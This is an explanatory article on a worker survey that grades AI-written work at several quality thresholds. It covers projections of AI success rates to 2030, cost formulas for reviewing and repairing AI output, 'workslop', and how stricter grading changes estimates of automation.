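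An employer who uses a small model from 2023–24 and needs minimally sufficient work could switch to a larger model of the same age or a newer model of the same size. On five-minute tasks, the larger model would raise the success rate by about nine percentage points and the newer one by about six. On 40-hour tasks, the larger model would raise it by four points and the newer one by more than eight.

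One explanation from Mertens and colleagues is that long tasks require AI to combine many short ones, which takes additional training and not just a bigger model. Another is that developers release small and large models in different patterns. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because a newer release date reflects everything that changed between the two groups, including training data and methods.

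The equation for frontier models does not separate model size from date either. Its group for the second quarter of 2024 consists of Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, while its group for the third quarter of 2025 includes smaller models such as GPT-5 mini. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues tried a stricter definition of the frontier, which left only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final quarter. With that definition, the doubling time rose from 3.8 to 4.4 months, and the halving times rose by only about 5%.

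### Projections to 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project these success rates for 2030, with the exact figure depending on task length:

| Quality threshold | Projected success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 88–97% |
| Average | 85–96% |
| Superior | 78–91% |

To make the projections, they extend the release date in the equation beyond August 2025 and leave everything else unchanged. If an AI's odds of success on some task are now *O*, its odds *t* years later are

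*O* · e^(δ*t*)

With a δ of 0.411, the odds of success grow by about half each year. On one-hour tasks, they were 2.6 in August 2025, a success rate of 72%. By the start of 2030, 4.4 years later, they would be 2.6 × 6.1, or about 16, a success rate of 94%.

Progress in percentage points slows as the success rate nears 100%, although the odds of success keep growing at the same pace. By the same equation, AI would reach a 95% success rate on a task of median length in late 2030, but 99% only in late 2034. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect near-perfect work to take several years longer, which matters most for tasks where errors have serious consequences.

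Mertens and colleagues consider the projections an upper bound because they think progress may slow. Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Algorithms may be improving more slowly, and physical limits may slow improvements in chips. They also warn that the choice of curve matters most at very high success rates, where they have the least data. However, one alternative curve gave similar projections.

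Rater error also limits how high measured success rates can go. If raters wrongly reject one acceptable response in ten, even an AI whose work was always acceptable would score only about 90% in a future survey, short of the 97% at the top of the range. The problem is probably worst for superior work, because two competent raters can easily disagree about whether a good report is better than average.

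### Has progress continued at this pace?

Evidence on models from 2026 has to come from other kinds of work. On software tasks, AI has recently improved faster than its long-term trend. After enlarging its task collection in January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days among models released since the start of 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR explains on its results page that it did not fit a curve that levels off, partly because it sees no sign of a slowdown.

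Forecasters who relied on the older trend underestimated progress. Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and by November the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, at the top of Cotra's range.

The pace also seems to have increased. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR concluded that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration by helping with Anthropic's research, but had no decisive evidence of this. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

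If the survey's yearly gain had also risen 1.9-fold in October 2025, AI would reach the 94% success rate on one-hour tasks around the start of 2028 instead of 2030. Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as an upper bound because progress might slow, but progress could also exceed the projections, since they don't account for AI speeding up its own development.

But faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to reports and training plans. Developers improve AI partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. As Newsroom America explains, this works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In METR's November update, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's late-2026 tests, AI completed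 no task to Epoch's employee standard.

For freelance work, the two measures of pace again give different results. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The odds of success rose more than sevenfold in those nine months, while the survey's trend is a 50% rise in a year. But the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%. At that pace it would halve in about 3.5 years, which is within the survey's range for superior work. Part of the gain came from the later systems' better working conditions.

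### What changed between April and July

The April version of the survey used the same 41 models but far fewer ratings, so comparing the two versions shows which results still hold with a larger sample. The task lengths and success rates in this table come from the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the frontier models in each version, at the minimally sufficient threshold.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
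|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Ratings of frontier models | 8,953 | 31,596 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.369 | 0.411 |
| Slope | −0.387 | −0.308 |
| Failure rate halves in | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Feasible task length doubles in | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Success on one-hour tasks, August 2025 | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Feasible task length at 50%, May 2024 | 16 hours | 30 hours |
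| Feasible task length at 50%, August 2025 | 240 hours | 1,300 hours |

The feasible task length for models released in August 2025 grew more than fivefold between the two versions, but the success rate changed by less than a percentage point on one-hour tasks and rose only from 60% to 63% on 24-hour tasks.

For the earlier models, the task length at a required success rate of 60% changed much less between versions than the length at 50%. For May 2024, it was just under an hour and a half in both versions. Many tasks in the survey are about that long, so this part of the curve is based on plenty of ratings. The 50% length is much longer, and the survey has few ratings for tasks of that length.

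The April version is also inconsistent about this length. Its text gives a 50% length of three to four hours for the leading models of the second quarter of 2024, but its equation gives at least 12 hours for any model released in that quarter. The text's figure may be shorter because the group included older models, such as GPT-4 from March 2023. For the same period, the July summary by Mertens and colleagues reports a success rate of about 60% on tasks of an hour and a half, which both equations give.

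The doubling time fell from 3.8 to 2.7 months, mostly because the curve became flatter. The change in the yearly gain alone would have reduced it to 3.4 months. The new estimate is below the April version's 90% confidence interval of 2.9 to 4.6 months.

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the change in method between April and July. Participants saw the responses in random order, which gives a flatter curve, in only a quarter of the April ratings, compared with 79% of the July ones. Weighting April's slopes for random and non-random order by July's proportions gives about −0.25 for all models, slightly flatter than the −0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found in July. The switch to random order could explain the whole change in the pooled curve's slope, without any change in what the AI could do.

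The projections changed less between April and July than the headline ranges suggest, because the July range is for a year later. In April, Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 80–95% by 2029 for minimally sufficient work, while the July range is 88–97% by 2030. For 24-hour tasks at the start of 2029, the April equation gives 84% and the July equation gives 87%. The July equation gives 91% a year later, so the later date accounts for about half of the increase from 84% to 91%.

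METR's estimates also changed when it enlarged its task collection. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The largest change, GPT-4's, was a factor of 2.3, less than half the change in the survey's 50% length for August 2025. A smaller change is expected because METR's curves are steeper.

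## What stricter grading means for employers and for estimates of automation

An employer can put a price on a success rate by assuming a simple routine. The AI does the task, a person checks the result, and someone redoes the work by hand if it falls short. With *A* for the cost of using the AI, *R* for the cost of the review, *p* for the success rate and *H* for the cost of doing the task by hand, the expected cost is

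*A* + *R* + (1 − *p*) · *H*

Suppose the task takes a person three hours at $50 an hour, so *H* is $150. The review takes 20 minutes ($16.67) and the AI costs $1. The median task in the worker survey takes 2.75 hours, so the survey's overall success rates are a reasonable guide.

| Quality threshold | Success rate | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | $77.67 | 48% |
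| Average | 49.7% | $93.12 | 38% |
| Superior | 27% | $127.17 | 15% |

As a share of the cost of human work, the saving is

*p* − (*A* + *R*) / *H*

The second term is the break-even success rate, here $17.67 / $150, or about 12%. Each percentage point of success above that rate saves one percent of the cost. Raising the threshold from minimally sufficient to average therefore reduces this employer's saving by about ten percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the one on feasible task length, which fell about twentyfold for the leading models of mid-2024. The success rates are averages for models released up to August 2025, and a current model would probably save more.

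### The same sum in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula for GDPval. Their tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, worth $361, and reviewing the AI's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. Because the AI cost less than a dollar, the break-even rate is about 24%, twice the rate in the example.

The cost estimates count the AI's work as a success only if graders rated it better than the expert's. GPT-4o met this standard 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5 met it 39% of the time and would have cut costs by about 15%.

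Review time accounts for most of the difference between the two break-even rates. If checking the three-hour task took the same share of the working time as in GDPval, it would take 49 minutes, and the saving on superior work would disappear. But review may be quicker in an ordinary office, where a manager has one report to approve, than in GDPval, where graders compared several pieces of work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider trying the AI again after each failure. In their calculation, unlimited attempts would cut the cost with GPT-5 by about 39%, but nearly double it with GPT-4o. They assume every attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic if the AI fails some tasks every time. It is safer to try again only if the chance of success after a failure is above the break-even rate.

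### When the review misses errors

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer catches every failure. A less careful reviewer makes the AI look cheaper, because the company doesn't pay to redo bad work that the reviewer misses. The next table keeps the success rate at 60% and assumes that people's own work never fails. Its last column shows how much harm the average piece of released bad work would have to do to cancel the saving.

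| Failures caught | Apparent saving | Share of all work that is bad and gets released | Loss per bad piece that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 0% | – |
| 90% | 52% | 4% | about $1,960 |
| 70% | 60% | 12% | about $750 |
| 50% | 68% | 20% | about $510 |
| None (no review) | 99% | 40% | about $370 |

A company that tracks only labour costs would conclude from the second column that its worst reviewers were its best.

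Assuming that human work is perfect biases the comparison against the AI. Suppose one in ten human reports fails and nobody checks them. If a reviewer catches 70% of the AI's failures, the loss per bad report that cancels the saving rises from $750 to about $1,900, because the company would release some bad work even without the AI. If people fail more than one time in six, trying the AI first is cheaper and also releases less bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out flawed human work and the time spent reviewing it.

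Employees also have their own reasons to skip the review. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output. The worker weighs their own effort against how much a failure would hurt them personally, which may be much less than it would hurt the company.

The three-hour task shows how far apart the two can be. With *L* for the loss from a released failure, and a review that catches everything, skipping the review pays once the AI's success rate exceeds

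1 − *R* / (*L* − *H*)

If a failure costs the company $1,000, the company benefits from checking every report unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For a worker who would bear only $200 of that loss and has to redo failed work in their own time, the threshold is 67%. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the company wants every report checked, but the worker has no reason to check them.

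Huang and colleagues prove that such behaviour can change abruptly. A slightly better AI, or a slightly worse reviewer, can move a worker from careful checking to none at all. Improving the AI can therefore lower the quality of the work the company receives from some workers, even if they behave rationally. This is a theoretical result, and the model leaves out professional pride and the fear of being caught.

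### When a failure does serious harm

An average loss doesn't show how often AI makes a disastrous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the severity of a sample of GPT-5's failures. The experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. Since GPT-5 failed on at most 61% of its attempts, at most about 1 in 55 attempts was catastrophic.

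The average saving with GPT-5 was about $55 per task. If reviewers catch nine in ten catastrophic results, they miss about one in every 550 tasks. If that one does more than about $30,000 of damage, it cancels the savings from all 550. A wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent filing could easily do that. Human experts make catastrophic mistakes too, but GDPval has no figure for how often.

### When someone can repair the draft

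The cost formula counts every failed response as worthless, which is too harsh. At least 30% of the responses in the worker survey scored 4 to 6, meaning they were useful with edits. Suppose a person can bring any response that scored 4 or more up to the required level in an hour, and has to redo the remaining 10% or so from scratch.

| Quality threshold | Saving if people redo every failure | Saving if people repair drafts that scored 4 or more |
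|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 48% | 68% |
| Average | 38% | 65% |
| Superior | 15% | 57% |

Repairing drafts raises the saving at every threshold and greatly narrows the differences between thresholds. The last figure is the least certain, because turning an adequate report into an excellent one may take much longer than an hour. Some drafts also rest on a bad idea that editing won't fix.

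A loss can become a saving if fixing failed work costs even slightly less than starting again. GPT-4o would have broken even in GDPval if fixes had cost 13% less, on average, than starting again. But people can lose the saving if they spend too long fixing a poor draft. For superior work in the example, the saving disappears if the average fix takes about three hours and 45 minutes, which is longer than the task itself.

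The worker survey did not measure how long it takes to fix the AI's work. For an employer who plans to edit that work, the repair time matters more than whether the threshold is 7 or 8.

### Which standard suits which work

An internal draft can have the lowest threshold, but only if the person who requested it is going to rewrite it. A score of 4 may then be enough, and at least 90% of the survey's responses reached that. A draft sent to a colleague who doesn't expect to edit it needs a higher score.

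Work for clients needs a higher threshold, because clients can compare it with other suppliers' work. An 8 is a natural choice. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants said that AI drafts became valuable mainly once someone had made them safe to send. They checked the content, traced the sources of claims and adapted the text to local circumstances. Sometimes a draft needed so much repair that they abandoned it.

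Skipping such checks can be embarrassing. According to Fortune, the consulting firm Deloitte produced reports full of fabrications for government clients in Australia and Canada, and a law firm publicly apologized for fake AI-generated citations in a bankruptcy filing.

Legal and medical documents can have a quality threshold of 7, provided the required success rate is very high. Raising the threshold to 9 is the wrong remedy, because a plainly written contract is good enough if it protects the client, and even a brilliant brief is unacceptable if it cites one invented precedent. By the formula for skipping review, a three-hour document whose failure costs $10,000 needs a success rate of 99.8% before anyone should send it unread. The survey's success rate for legal work was about 50%, so a lawyer has to read every document.

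### When one step feeds the next

Quality matters more when another step depends on the AI's output. If three steps in a row must all succeed, and each has the survey's overall success rate, the sequence succeeds 22% of the time at the minimally sufficient threshold and 12% at the average one, although the success rate for each step is only ten points lower. At the superior threshold, the sequence succeeds 2% of the time.

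That does not always make it sensible to check every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a company that lets AI do several steps in a row, checks only the last output and runs the whole sequence again if it fails. With *t* for the time one check takes, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on for the success rates of the steps, the expected time is

*t* / (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … )

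In the paper's main example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the units are arbitrary). The AI's success rates are 95%, 30% and 90%, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to the AI and checking only the final result takes an average of 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time, but repeating the whole sequence until it succeeds still takes less time than having a person do the first step.

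Stricter grading changes the best arrangement. Suppose these success rates are for minimally sufficient work and fall at higher thresholds by the same proportions as in the worker survey.

| Quality threshold | Cheapest arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | AI does all three steps, one check at the end | 15.6 minutes |
| Average | AI does all three steps, checks after the second and third | 23.3 minutes |
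| Superior | A person does everything | 39 minutes |

The extra check at the average threshold stops bad work from the second step before it reaches the third. At the superior threshold, the AI would have to repeat the steps so often that checking its work would take longer than doing the job.

These results depend on a final check that reveals every earlier mistake. A programmer can often test finished code by running it, but a reader of a polished report may be unable to tell that its data came from the wrong year. When the final output hides earlier errors, the company has to check the intermediate steps.

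### Poor work passed on to colleagues

The cost formula counts the review as a cost to the company, whoever does it. In an office, someone who sends AI-generated work may save time by leaving the review to the recipient. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call such work "workslop" when it looks finished but lacks substance.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Each incident took almost two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12).

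BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that recipients in a sample of 1,004 spent an hour and 51 minutes on each incident, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. The sender therefore saved up to an hour and a half, but the company lost about 20 minutes overall. An employer who asked only the senders would have recorded a productivity gain.

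Workers in a later survey made the same complaint. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI moved work to the recipient instead of eliminating it. Some had to check claims or cut long documents down to what mattered. It didn't help when senders labelled the work as AI-generated and asked the reader to verify it, which one respondent compared to "subcontracting the work to ME".

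These surveys show that the problem exists and annoys people, but not that AI has made offices less productive. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that BetterUp's survey doesn't compare AI work with what people would have sent without AI. Someone who sends a careless AI report might have written a careless one by hand, and it might have been worse. BetterUp also asked people about time lost to bad AI work but not about time saved by good AI work, so the results can't show whether AI saved or lost time overall.

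The question is also weak because it covered work that respondents *believed* was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low in quality or apparently lacking in effort. Recipients may blame AI for bad human writing, and they will often miss AI's part in good work. Each respondent applied their own idea of low quality, so the 15.4% can't be compared with the worker survey's failure rate. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers its platform as the solution.

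A company could get a better answer by recording the recipient's time for a random sample of documents, with and without AI, and adding it to the sender's time.

### From a success rate to an estimate of automation

The worker survey's 60% is a share of responses to screened, text-based tasks, which make up about 63% of the O*NET catalogue. If all the excluded tasks counted as failures, the success rate across the whole catalogue would be 38% at the minimally sufficient threshold, 31% at the average one and 17% at the superior one.

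Even these lower figures are not shares of working time, because a task in the catalogue may take up half of someone's week or ten minutes a month. Mertens and colleagues give other reasons not to treat the success rate as the share of work AI could take over. Their survey probably overrepresents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit, and AI may do worse in the others. They also gave the AI the facts it needed, which a real company might be unable to collect cheaply or legally, and did not examine whether using the AI would justify the cost of fitting it into a company's systems.

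Other estimates have a less obvious quality threshold. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task as exposed to AI if AI could at least halve the time it takes "at equivalent quality". It weights tasks by their share of the job, and warns that the result is not the share of an occupation that will be automated. An AI draft that scores 5 and needs an hour's editing could make a three-hour task count as exposed, though the same draft counts as a failure in the worker survey. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) requires quality, reliability and cost to be good enough for typical employers to use less human labour. That is closer to the decision an employer faces, but "good enough" could mean a 7 in one industry and a 9 in another.

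Counting failed tasks can considerably lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In the fourth report of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic used time savings in users' conversations to estimate that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. After it accounted for failed tasks, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for its chat service and 1.0 for the interface that businesses mostly use. The data are from November 2025, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

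If the gain falls in proportion to the success rate, tightening the threshold by the equivalent of moving from 7 to 8 would reduce the gain from 1.2 points to about 1.0. Counting failures also changes the ranking of occupations. Anthropic found that data entry keyers and radiologists were more affected than a simple count of AI-assisted tasks suggests, and teachers and software developers were less affected.

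The order of a job's steps also affects whether using AI is the cheapest option. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has four steps, two of which AI does fairly well. If those two are next to each other, the cheapest plan gives both to the AI and checks the work once. If they alternate with steps AI does badly, the cheapest plan uses no AI. An exposure index would give both arrangements the same 50% score. The quality threshold matters even when the two steps are adjacent. The AI's success rate on each is 70%. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average work would, if it had the same proportional effect here, lower that rate to 58%, and doing both steps by hand would then be cheaper.

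High standards also favour dividing a task between people and AI. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate a company should make its AI for 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products. The last few points of accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than the first ones, so companies often save most by accepting a less accurate system and having people handle the difficult cases. For a single firm, automation was worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks. The share rises sharply if many firms split the cost of one system, as they do when they buy access to a general-purpose language model.

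A capable and profitable system may still go unused for years. Mertens and colleagues say adoption could take substantially longer than the capability improvements they project.

### Two readings of the April findings

Journalists covering the first version of the worker survey had to explain its quality threshold in a sentence or two. Fortune's headline in April 2026 said that "Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'". The article compared AI to a disenchanted intern and reported that AI models "scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks".

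The 65% is the share of responses that scored 7 or higher. The article doesn't make clear that only about a tenth of all responses scored exactly 7, and that about half scored 8 or 9, which the raters considered at least as good as an average worker's.

Fortune also took the low success rate at a score of 9 as evidence that AI struggles with complicated tasks. But the survey's three success rates are for the same tasks and responses, so the lower rate comes from stricter grading, not harder tasks. The article also described the survey's measure of task length as the time the AI had to complete a task, when it is the time a person would need.

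Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* described the threshold better. It said that AI could complete about 65% of text-based tasks "at a minimally acceptable level", and that good enough is not the same as reliable. But it conflated quality with reliability by contrasting "good enough" with "high-quality, error-free work".

Axios went furthest beyond the evidence when it concluded that AI will not replace workers en masse, because the survey measured what AI can write, not what employers will do with it. Mertens and colleagues expect workers to see the change coming but say a fast rise could still be quite disruptive.

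One story thus used the 65% figure to portray AI as mediocre, and another used it to suggest that jobs are safe. The first portrayal would have been harder to justify alongside the share of responses at each score.

### Should the bar be low or high?

The best argument for a low bar is that employers already accept adequate work from people, sometimes after asking for changes. An estimate that holds AI to a higher standard than employees understates how much of their work it can replace. When METR asked software maintainers to review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers rejected 32% of the changes.

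GDPval shows that a high bar can count a lot of usable work as failure. GPT-5's work beat the human expert's only 39% of the time, but experts who regraded a sample of its failures rated just 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. They judged the rest acceptable but weaker than the human expert's work, or even better than it. At least 82% of GPT-5's work was therefore usable. Using that rate in the cost formula raises the saving from 15% to about 58%, with no change in the AI.

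The argument for a high bar is that AI replaces only part of a job as long as someone has to read everything it produces, because the company still employs a person who understands the work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI work goes unchecked only when it feeds into another AI step, and a person still checks the end result. To replace the worker completely, AI has to produce work that can be used without checking, and for most documents 60% or even 82% is far too low for that.

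Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different estimates. A low bar suits an estimate of how much time AI could save people who stay in their jobs, while an estimate of how many jobs could disappear needs a stricter one. The stricter bar should mostly require a higher success rate rather than a higher score. An employer can do without a reviewer if the AI's work always scores a 7, but still needs one if half the work scores a 9 and the other half is useless.

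Companies also check human work, which people who favour a high bar sometimes overlook. If a supervisor already spends 20 minutes reviewing each employee's report, reviewing the AI's report instead adds no cost, and the break-even rate in the example falls from 12% to less than 1%.

### What a study should report

Employers differ in their thresholds, so a study should publish the share of responses at every score, not only the share that passed. Readers can work out the shares that scored 7, 8 and 9 by subtracting the worker survey's published rates from one another, but they can't do this for each score from 1 to 6. An employer who plans to fix drafts needs to know how many scored 6 and how many scored 4. An average can't replace these figures, because a mean of 6.92 could come from consistently decent work or from a mix of excellent and useless responses.

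Reports should state the pass mark next to every success rate, in the words the graders saw. "60% of responses were usable without edits" is only a few words longer than "60% success" and much harder to misread. A separate count of dangerous failures would help in law and medicine, where a single overall score can hide them.

Researchers who report a feasible task length should also report the success rate they required, and preferably the success rates at several other lengths. They could also time the reviews and repairs for a small sample of tasks, so that employers could use measurements instead of guesses in the cost formula.

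Finally, the same graders should score human work on the same tasks without knowing who produced it. About 600 human responses would be enough to estimate a success rate near 60% to within four percentage points, and rating them would add only 1% to the worker survey's 60,845 ratings. The main expense would be producing the responses, which would cost about $320,000 at $50 an hour because the survey's tasks take 10.6 hours on average. Limiting the comparison to tasks of an hour or less would bring this below $30,000, but it wouldn't show how people compare with AI on long tasks.
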